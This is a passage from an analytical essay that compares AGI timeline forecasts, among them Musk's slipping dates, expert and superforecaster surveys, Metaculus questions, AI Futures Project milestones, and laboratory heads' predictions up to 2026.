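Musk's statements of April 2024 and January 2026 are the best to compare because he used nearly the same words in both. In April 2024, he expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Twenty-one and a half months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he expected it by the end of 2026, 12 months later than his earlier date.

His outer limit slipped further. In the 2024 interview he also said "probably next year, within two years", according to a Reuters report that Tangermann quotes in *Within Two Years, AI Will Be “Smarter Than the Smartest Human”*. That put the limit in April 2026. At Davos he moved it to the end of 2027, nearly 21 months after the earlier limit, so it had slipped by almost a month for every month between the two statements.

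Marcus describes the August 2026 post as the old prediction moved from 2025 to 2027. Musk moved the date by only one year while keeping roughly the same wording. He added the other year when he predicted a new event, superhuman ability at anything digital, and that harder standard could explain the whole added year. Musk had also already given the end of 2027 as his outer limit in January, so he may not have changed his mind between January and August.

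The same caution applies to Musk's September forecast, to which he added "or maybe 2028, at the latest". He was replying to François Chollet, who had predicted in 2021 that fields including physics, biology and archaeology would come to depend on computing. The extra year may allow for physical work, such as archaeological digs.

Musk's forecasts about humanity as a whole have slipped more steadily. He said "in 5 years" in April 2024 and "around five years" in July 2026, which moved the deadline by about 27 months, though five years is a round number and not meant to be exact to the month. This slip doesn't fit his own argument. If AI's ability follows a curve of computing power that he can already see, the date should move only if the curve turns out to be flatter than he thought.

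### The argument from computing power

Musk gave his reasons in the April 2024 interview, which Marcus quotes at length in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk said the amount of AI hardware coming online was increasing "at least by a factor of 10 every year", and perhaps every six to nine months, before settling on at least tenfold every nine months. He said that this growth, combined with "many, many software breakthroughs", produced a curve that "looks insane".

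Tenfold growth every nine months is about 21.5-fold a year (10 to the power of 12/9), and tenfold every six months is 100-fold a year.

The research group Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means doubling about every nine months. Chip sales are a reasonable check on Musk's claim because he was also talking about new hardware, not the total installed. His lowest figure was 1.7 times the growth in 2023, and his preferred figure, tenfold every nine months, was 3.6 times that growth. Growth then slowed, and compared with the rate since 2024, the two figures were too high by factors of 4 and nearly 9.

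The effect on his date is large. At his lowest rate, new AI hardware would have grown about 54-fold between the interview and the end of 2025. The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI needed this much growth to pass any one human, and shows when the hardware would have reached it at other rates.

| Growth a year | Growth from April 2024 to the end of 2025 | When growth reaches 54-fold |
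|---|---|---|
| 21.5-fold (Musk's preferred figure) | About 200-fold | July 2025 |
| 10-fold (his lowest figure) | 54-fold | End of 2025 |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI, 2023) | 22-fold | June 2026 |
| 2.5-fold (Epoch AI, since 2024) | 5-fold | August 2028 |

With the growth rate corrected, Musk's argument gives a date in 2028. The calculation depends on the assumption about the 54-fold increase, which Musk never stated. It does show that he could honestly have said he moved his date because hardware had grown more slowly than he expected. But when he restated the forecast at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he extrapolated that AI would be 10,000 times better in four years, which again means a tenfold improvement each year. Marcus, whose reply Mind Matters quotes, objected that Musk cited no source and ignored possible shortages of data and computing power.

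Musk could answer that he had always counted software too. To turn hardware growth of 2.5-fold into tenfold growth overall, better software would have to make each chip four times as useful every year. That may be possible, but he gave no figure for it. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* reports that he said in the April interview that chips had been the bottleneck the year before and that the electrical transformers that supply data centers could become scarce in the next one to three years. Those shortages, which he raised in the same conversation, are a good reason to doubt a hundredfold increase a year.

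Musk got the date wrong, but he was right to expect AI to change rapidly. The best evidence is that between early 2024 and late 2026, models went from writing unreliable essays to helping solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, even with far less new hardware than he had predicted.

None of this shows that more computing power must produce an AI better than people at everything, an objection Marcus made in a February 2025 article for Fortune. He traced Musk's date to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that adding computing power to the training of AI models is enough to reach superintelligence. Yigit Ihlamur, an AI researcher and investor, told PYMNTS that "Elon is right" but made a weaker prediction, that AI would be smarter than us in more areas, "but not all areas".

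### Whether the prediction for the end of 2025 failed

Musk called the date a guess and said "probably around", so it is fair to allow him a few months' leeway. The "within two years" version of the forecast runs until April 2026.

Marcus wrote that to win his bet, he would only have to find one piece of intellectual work that the very best humans could do and AI couldn't. He then listed tasks that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. Several were physical, including cleaning an unfamiliar house and riding a mountain bike through a forest. These made his test too hard, because Musk had said "smarter", and a person can be brilliant without having such physical skills. But the list also included learning almost any new video game within a few hours, writing legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and, for the most gifted people, making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

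The prediction also fails on less demanding tests. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100 on the ten-domain scale, with a zero for storing new memories, and the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI competition solved only 24% of the puzzles. An AI could have some gaps and still be smarter than any human on average, but these gaps are in remembering and in working out something new, which are close to the center of what people mean by "smart".

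Musk's forecast would be correct on a very loose reading, in which "smarter" means knowing more facts. A chatbot of 2025 knows more about law, medicine and Korean grammar than any individual, and Altman said in September 2025 that OpenAI's newest model was smarter than he was. However, chatbots already knew more facts than any individual in April 2024, when Musk was predicting something that hadn't happened yet.

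Musk's own later statements are the best evidence that the prediction failed. In December 2025, weeks before the deadline, he told staff at his company xAI that AGI might come as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), which cites Business Insider. At Davos, three weeks after the deadline, he said AI smarter than any human was still to come.

The results of his other expired forecasts are more mixed. The 2020 forecast failed too, since AI was not vastly smarter than humans by July 2025. Musk had added that this wouldn't mean "everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird", and many people would agree that things got weird. (The Irish Times' *Elon Musk* reprints the interview.) The 2023 forecast, due in late November 2026, is arguably right in Sato's version, which required only one of three achievements. Mathematics is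 neither physics nor technology, but only a strict judge would give no credit for the open problems that AI helped to solve in 2026. The October 2024 forecast can't be wrong, because Musk said only that AI would be able to do anything a human can do "possibly within the next year or two".

### The bets Musk didn't take

Marcus has tried several times to get Musk to commit to clear terms. In the spring of 2022, Musk told Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it, and within days he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa were offering $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, they recalled that Musk's promised self-driving taxis still hadn't arrived and accused him of having "misled the public about how far we still have to go". According to The Next Web (2022), the terms were five predictions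 about what AI would still be unable to do in 2029, ranging from things most people find easy to things that need expertise.

In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's end-of-2025 date, and investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't reply to Marcus, and his representatives didn't reply to The Wall Street Journal. Marcus repeated the million-dollar offer in October 2024 and once more after the post of August 31, 2026, again without an answer.

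Musk's silence about Marcus's offer to bet isn't good evidence that he doubted his own forecasts. *Elon Musk* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, puts his fortune at more than a trillion dollars, so a million-dollar bet would be like a ten-cent bet for someone with $100,000. The 2024 terms also favored Marcus, who needed only one counterexample, and Marcus admitted that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the bet either. But Musk could have proposed his own terms. The main thing his forecasts lack is an agreed meaning for "smarter than any one human", which a bet would have made the two men settle before the deadline.

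Marcus was right about 2025. His September 2026 argument against the new date is weaker, because it relies largely on what AI can't do yet, including ten challenges he had set out with the researcher Miles Brundage. Musk's new date was then still 16 months away, and the models had changed a great deal in the previous 16 months.

### xAI, SpaceX and Tesla

Musk has money at stake in what people believe about AI. When he gave the end-of-2025 date, xAI was trying to raise billions of dollars. The journalist Chris Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported a target valuation of $18 billion and noted that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is selling. By the end of 2025, Musk was telling xAI's staff to expect $20 billion to $30 billion of funding a year. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so his AI forecasts also affect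 the value of his rocket company. In August 2026 he was still explaining why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, although Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thought the explanation made no sense.

In March 2026 Musk also said that Tesla would be one of the companies to build AGI, and probably the first to build AGI that can do physical work, in the form of its humanoid Optimus robots. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) reports that Tesla delivered 9% fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, and that its revenue fell about 3%, the first yearly fall in its history. Its market value was still around $1.5 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect it to become an AI and robotics company. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot now at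 work was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human".

Musk's two AI businesses, Tesla and xAI, also compete to develop AGI, and he hasn't made clear which of them will own it. According to Electrek, xAI has told its investors that it will build the AI for Tesla's Optimus robot, and Tesla shareholders have sued Musk, alleging that he used Tesla's resources to build up xAI. If he says that AGI is near, he helps both companies raise money.

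Gizmodo goes further and argues that Musk was never sincerely worried about AI, since he signed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023 while setting up his own AI company. The timing does look bad. But in the 2020 interview, before xAI existed, his friends were already calling his warnings "Elon's crusade", and he was predicting AI far smarter than humans within five years. Tesla stood to gain from talk of AI even then, so his motives weren't pure, but the need to fund xAI can't explain warnings and predictions he made before it existed. He also doesn't always talk like a salesman. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic, a competitor, was the leader in AI, and that he still saw a risk from AI and robots.

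Musk's financial interests may affect his tone more than his dates. In 2024 he qualified his forecasts with "my guess" and "probably". In his post of August 31, 2026, he wrote without such qualification that AI "will be able to" do anything digital, though nothing in his earlier record justifies the greater confidence.

### His dates for self-driving cars

Musk has also made a longer series of dated predictions about self-driving cars. In 2016 he announced that every new Tesla had the hardware to drive itself. By Electrek's count, he said every year from 2019 through 2025 that Tesla would deliver full self-driving by the end of that year, and Tesla missed all seven deadlines. In early 2026 its robotaxi service in Austin had about 30 cars, most of them out of use most of the time, and they still carried safety monitors.

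Musk discussed this record at the DealBook Summit, where the interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked whether he ever regretted his timelines. According to the transcript in Rev (2023), he answered "Sure, of course", and called himself "naturally optimistic about time scales". He said he wouldn't have started a rocket company or an electric car company without "pathological optimism". When Sorkin asked whether self-driving might take another five or ten years, Musk said "definitely not". He said it would be fair to criticize him for being late, "but I always deliver in the end".

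He also told Sorkin that he had given SpaceX and Tesla less than a 10% chance of success when they began. Musk seems to have been much too optimistic about how soon projects would succeed once they were under way, but not about whether they would succeed. Someone who trusts this pattern would accept his prediction that AI will surpass people but add several years to his date.

It is hard to say how many years to add to Musk's AI dates. Tesla had still not met his self-driving promise for the end of 2019 more than six years later. The same delay would move his end-of-2025 date for AI smarter than any human to 2032 or later. But two series of forecasts by one man are weak evidence for such a correction, especially when the forecasts are so different. The self-driving dates were promises about one company's product, which has to be safe on public roads almost every time. Any laboratory in the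 world could fulfil his AI forecast, and a system can excel at digital work while making mistakes that would be unacceptable in a car.

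## What researchers, forecasters and other laboratory heads expect

Musk expects AI to beat people at anything digital by the end of 2027, and Kurzweil expects AGI by 2029. Both dates are earlier than those in most surveys, but ordinary among people who run AI laboratories. Published dates for something like AGI range from the end of 2026 (Altman) to 2116.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

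The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The superforecasters have a record of accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026, including its first published date for AGI.

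The question defined AGI as an AI system on commercial sale that does two things. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It also costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The panelists were forecasting a vote, because the event happens when more than half of them agree that such a system exists. (A footnote in the same report describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

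The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will eventually be built. If the overall chance of that is 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half as large, or 40%. The chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, since the median of a group's answers to one question can't strictly be multiplied by its median answer to another, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound several years more optimistic than they are.

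The panel has answered the AGI question only once, so we can't tell whether its forecast has changed. The institute did repeat a question, after nine months, about how important AI will be in 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

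A tournament the institute ran until October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, allows a rough comparison over a longer period. It asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030 and about 20% by 2050. Their 2026 answers imply a little over 40% by 2050, about twice as much. Experts had already given about 45% by 2050 in the 2022 tournament, though at most fifteen of them answered. Because the newer question depends on a panel's vote rather than Bostrom's opinion, only the superforecasters' shift is large enough to be meaningful.

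The panel's short-term forecasts already look slow. The panel also predicted progress on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, in hours of skilled human work. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

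Experts expected the record to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. METR estimates the long-run pace at about one doubling every seven months, which would take the record to eight hours in early 2027. Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 Astra at the same success rate is far lower, at 70 minutes, so any single measurement may be unreliable. A panel that underestimates progress in software could still be right about AGI, since its definition covers every desk job, but in forecasting AGI for 2050, the experts seem to have assumed a slowdown that hadn't begun when they answered.

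### Two wordings, seventy years apart

AI Impacts, the research project that reconstructed Kurzweil's argument for 2045, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in late 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their forecasts are out of date because they predate most of the progress described so far, but the survey is still the clearest demonstration of how much a forecast date can depend on how the question is worded.

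Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

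The researchers' date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than their date for machines being able to do every task. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

The answers may conflict for several reasons. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. The word "task" also suggests something short and well defined, like the exercises on which researchers test their models, while an occupation includes judgment, responsibility and dealing with other people. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual had to notice the conflict.

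Researchers' forecasts under the two wordings were much closer for the near future. They gave a 10% chance by 2027 when asked about tasks and by 2037 when asked about occupations, a gap of ten years. The forecast curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, and a small difference in probability on the flat part moves the date by decades. The year of even odds falls on that part, where dates are least stable. Comparing the 10% dates, or the probabilities for a fixed year such as 2035, would have shown more agreement.

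The wording of the question also affected the dates more than a year of news did. In the 2022 round, the 50% dates for the two questions were 2060 and 2164. In the next round, held after ChatGPT appeared, they were 13 and 48 years earlier. Both changes were smaller than the gap between the two questions' dates.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers and showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents. Combining them is sensible if both describe the same event, as logic suggests, but it hides an inconsistency between the two sets of answers, which anyone who reports only the combined curve should mention. Many people have reported only 2047, which is worse.

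The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a similar effect. In its first round in 2025, experts gave a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for the end of 2030, one that resembles AGI. Less than a year later, though they were if anything more impressed with AI, their answers implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The earlier question offered slow, moderate and rapid progress but no "none of these" option, so some of the 23% may mean only that experts thought the rapid scenario would be the closest match, a much weaker claim than that everything in it would happen.

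### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus has run two main questions about AGI since 2020, and both have detailed resolution criteria. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.

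The harder question asks for "general" AI. A copy of the rules from February 2026, in Metaculus' *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, again requires one system to do everything:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying to expose the machine
- control a robot that assembles a scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions
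- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields
- solve interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

These events differ a lot from the institute's AGI. All the tasks are short, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to hold down an office job. A system that did every office job would also fail if it couldn't assemble the Ferrari. Some of the delay may also come from a lack of testers, since a question can't resolve until somebody runs the Turing test.

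In mid-2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. For general AI, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. The median for weakly general AI had barely changed since October 2025, when it was October 2027. The median for general AI was June 2033 in October 2025 and April 2033 in February 2026, so it then moved more than two years earlier within months. That change may not be reliable, because a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog on September 4 gave that day's median as February 2033. It is safest to give the forecast for general AI only as the early 2030s.

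In a third Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and their median is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI that builds model cars. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the third question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it seems unlikely that forecasters expect superintelligence before general AI. More likely, many answer according to their own idea of AGI and pay little attention to the questions' rules.

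### The AI Futures Project's milestones

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The project's best-known forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. They publish median dates for several milestones, and press reports often give the date for one milestone as the date for another.

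The project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, and places superintelligence later still.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again. According to reader comments quoting the accompanying charts, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027.

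In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from the 2027 scenario, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The misunderstanding arose partly because the project's website displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions, which give later dates. The website now displays results based on Kokotajlo's assumptions.

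For its August update, the project used three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at an AI company. The forecasters prefer this last method, and its simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the forecast is May 2028.

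The weak point is the first number, today's uplift. Anthropic's staff put their own at about 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. If the other two numbers stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives in September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and in the spring of 2030 with an uplift of 1.04. Disagreement about how useful AI is now, which is in principle a matter of fact, therefore moves the date by two and a half years.

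One reader objected that a speed-up for human programmers doesn't show that AI can manage without them, since any multiple of zero programmers is zero. Another replied that AI is gradually taking over the work and will eventually be able to do all of it, so the speed-up indicates how far this has gone. The reply seems to work only if the last few tasks aren't much harder than the rest.

Forecasts based on time horizons can differ even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing a single parameter in the project's model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the project's, and forecasts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032.

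Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and milestone, but their forecasts differ by about two years. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest difference in their views beyond the model was probably one of "vibes". Progress in coding agents makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer. Many other forecasters probably rely on intuition too, without saying so.

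All the project's dates since August also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. They leave out any delay from regulation or from companies that choose to slow down, as OpenAI did in September. Such delays would make the dates later.

### Amodei and Hassabis

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, forming what he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2025 he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

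In February 2026 Amodei gave probabilities for his forecast, which few laboratory heads do. He was about 90% confident that the "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and he gave roughly even odds to his hunch that it would take only one to three years. That range ends in early 2029, so his expected date is a year or two later than in his 2025 statement.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead moved his forecast earlier. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) lists his statements from 2026. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, with computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told The Wall Street Journal two to three years and said he kept moving the date closer.

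In calendar terms, Hassabis's June window ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his October window runs from October 2028 to October 2029. The start became eight months earlier and the end twenty months earlier, so the main change was that he no longer expected the slower outcomes. He gave no probability with either forecast.

Demis Hassabis sets a standard for AGI that few human physicists would meet. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) mentions his "Einstein test", in which a system that knows only the physics from before relativity has to work out the theory on its own.

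Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares people who have published at least two dated forecasts of roughly that event. Nearly everyone who updated during 2025 moved to a later date, including Amodei and the Metaculus community, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. They were all reading about the same new models, so a dozen forecasters who agree on 2030 provide much less evidence than a dozen independent ones would.

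### The case for later dates

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company. He thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. In his view, they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan.

LeCun supports this with a calculation about data. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of roughly three bytes each, or about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in around two megabytes a second through the eyes, also about 10¹⁴ bytes. From this, the child has learned how objects fall and how to clear a table. LeCun concludes that text contains too little about the world and that AI must learn from video and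 other sensory data.

The calculation is a good argument that text alone won't produce a household robot. It is a weaker argument about AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition requires no physical skills. People who are blind from birth also receive far less sensory data but are no less intelligent. LeCun's own dates aren't very late. In March 2024 he said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, but that October he spoke of years, if not a decade. By the second estimate, it would arrive by the mid-2030s, well before the institute's experts expect AGI.

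Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. More data covers more cases, but new ones keep arising. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and facts. The models that helped to solve open mathematical problems in 2026 count against the strong version of this argument, since no training example contained the answers. They don't refute the weaker claim that neural networks are less reliable on unfamiliar problems, and most jobs require reliability.

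In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents, who were mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The AAAI survey question wasn't about dates, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone can believe that scaling isn't enough and still expect researchers to find the missing ideas in three years. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since early 2025, as companies have added long reasoning, tools and teams of agents to their models. LeCun and Marcus differ from Hassabis mainly on whether the missing ideas are few and close to being found.

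### Inside and outside a laboratory

In August 2026, Anthropic put largely the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

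In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups also gave similar accounts of what AI can do now. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, while the median staff member's implied 17.1%.

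Experience explains some of the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the AI company staff and 26% of US adults said it let them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less. Programmers at an AI company have the best tools and do the kind of work at which AI is strongest. They may be seeing what other workers will see in two years, or generalizing from an unusual job.

People who think AI will soon transform the world are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they have a financial interest in its success. The survey can't separate these effects from inside knowledge. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that outside specialists also differ from laboratory heads, with the vast majority of the panel's forecasts falling far short of what those leaders were predicting.

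### Different events or different beliefs

In the AI Impacts survey, members of the same profession gave dates of 2047 and 2116 in the same months, so the gap comes from differences in the questions. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 and Lifland's of mid-2030 differ because of their beliefs, as both men were forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive.

The laboratory heads expect AGI before 2030, while the institute's experts say 2050. This is the most important gap between the forecasts, and differences in definition can't explain it. Amodei's standard is the ability of a Nobel Prize winner and Hassabis's is that of Einstein, both higher than that of a professional at the 90th percentile. If the two sides agreed about progress, the laboratory heads should therefore give the later dates.

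Other parts of the institute's definition do push its date back. The system must be on sale, not cost too much, convince most of the panel and succeed in every occupation. If a system had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each of 200 occupations, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of meeting it in all of them. These requirements could plausibly add several years, but are unlikely to add twenty.

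Most of the gap must therefore reflect different beliefs about progress, and the forecasts for software support this. The experts didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks four times out of five until 2030, while Kokotajlo expects a company to prefer AI to its entire engineering staff two years earlier. Panels have done fairly well on short-range questions of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, so the experts' apparent slowness in 2026 isn't typical of all such groups.

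Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is now close to those of Amodei and Hassabis and a little later than Kokotajlo's. Musk's is slightly earlier than theirs. Altman's is the earliest and depends most on what he chooses to call AGI.

| Source | Event | Date | Probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | None given | August 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | 50% | Mid-2026 |
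| Musk | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | None given | August 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 50% | April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 | 50%, at the fastest feasible pace | August 2026 |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" | 2027 to early 2029; by 2036 | About 50%; about 90% | February 2026 |
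| Hassabis, in 澎湃新闻 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | None given | October 2026 |
| Kurzweil | AGI | By 2029 | Above 50%, no figure given | January 2026 |
| US adults, in Sacher and colleagues | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030 | 39% of people expect it | August 2026 |
| Anthropic staff, in Sacher and colleagues | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030 | 91% of people expect it | August 2026 |
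| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | 50% | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 (February 2033 by another report) | 50% | Mid-2026 (September 2026) |
| METR | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 | Central result of a model | February 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 50% | Late 2023 |
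| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job | 2047 | 50%, if it happens this century (80%) | April–May 2026 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2050 | 50%, if it happens this century (80%) | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 | 50% | Late 2023 |

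## Whether the models of 2026 already count as AGI

If GPT-6 Astra was AGI when OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, Altman's forecast came true with almost four months to spare and Kurzweil's with more than three years, and most of the specialists surveyed that spring were wrong by decades. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to calling it AGI when he told reporters that AGI's arrival "might be about this model". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he expected one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next) to cross most people's threshold for AGI.

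Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra (an earlier post, since deleted, had said 300,000). Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and he clearly did, because Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a week after the launch that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a test. OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with each other. Huxiu notes that within ten days Altman said the company was not quite at AGI, chief research officer Mark Chen said it was 80% of the way there, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. According to Information Age, Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while conceding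 that it was "sort of" here.

### The case that AGI has arrived

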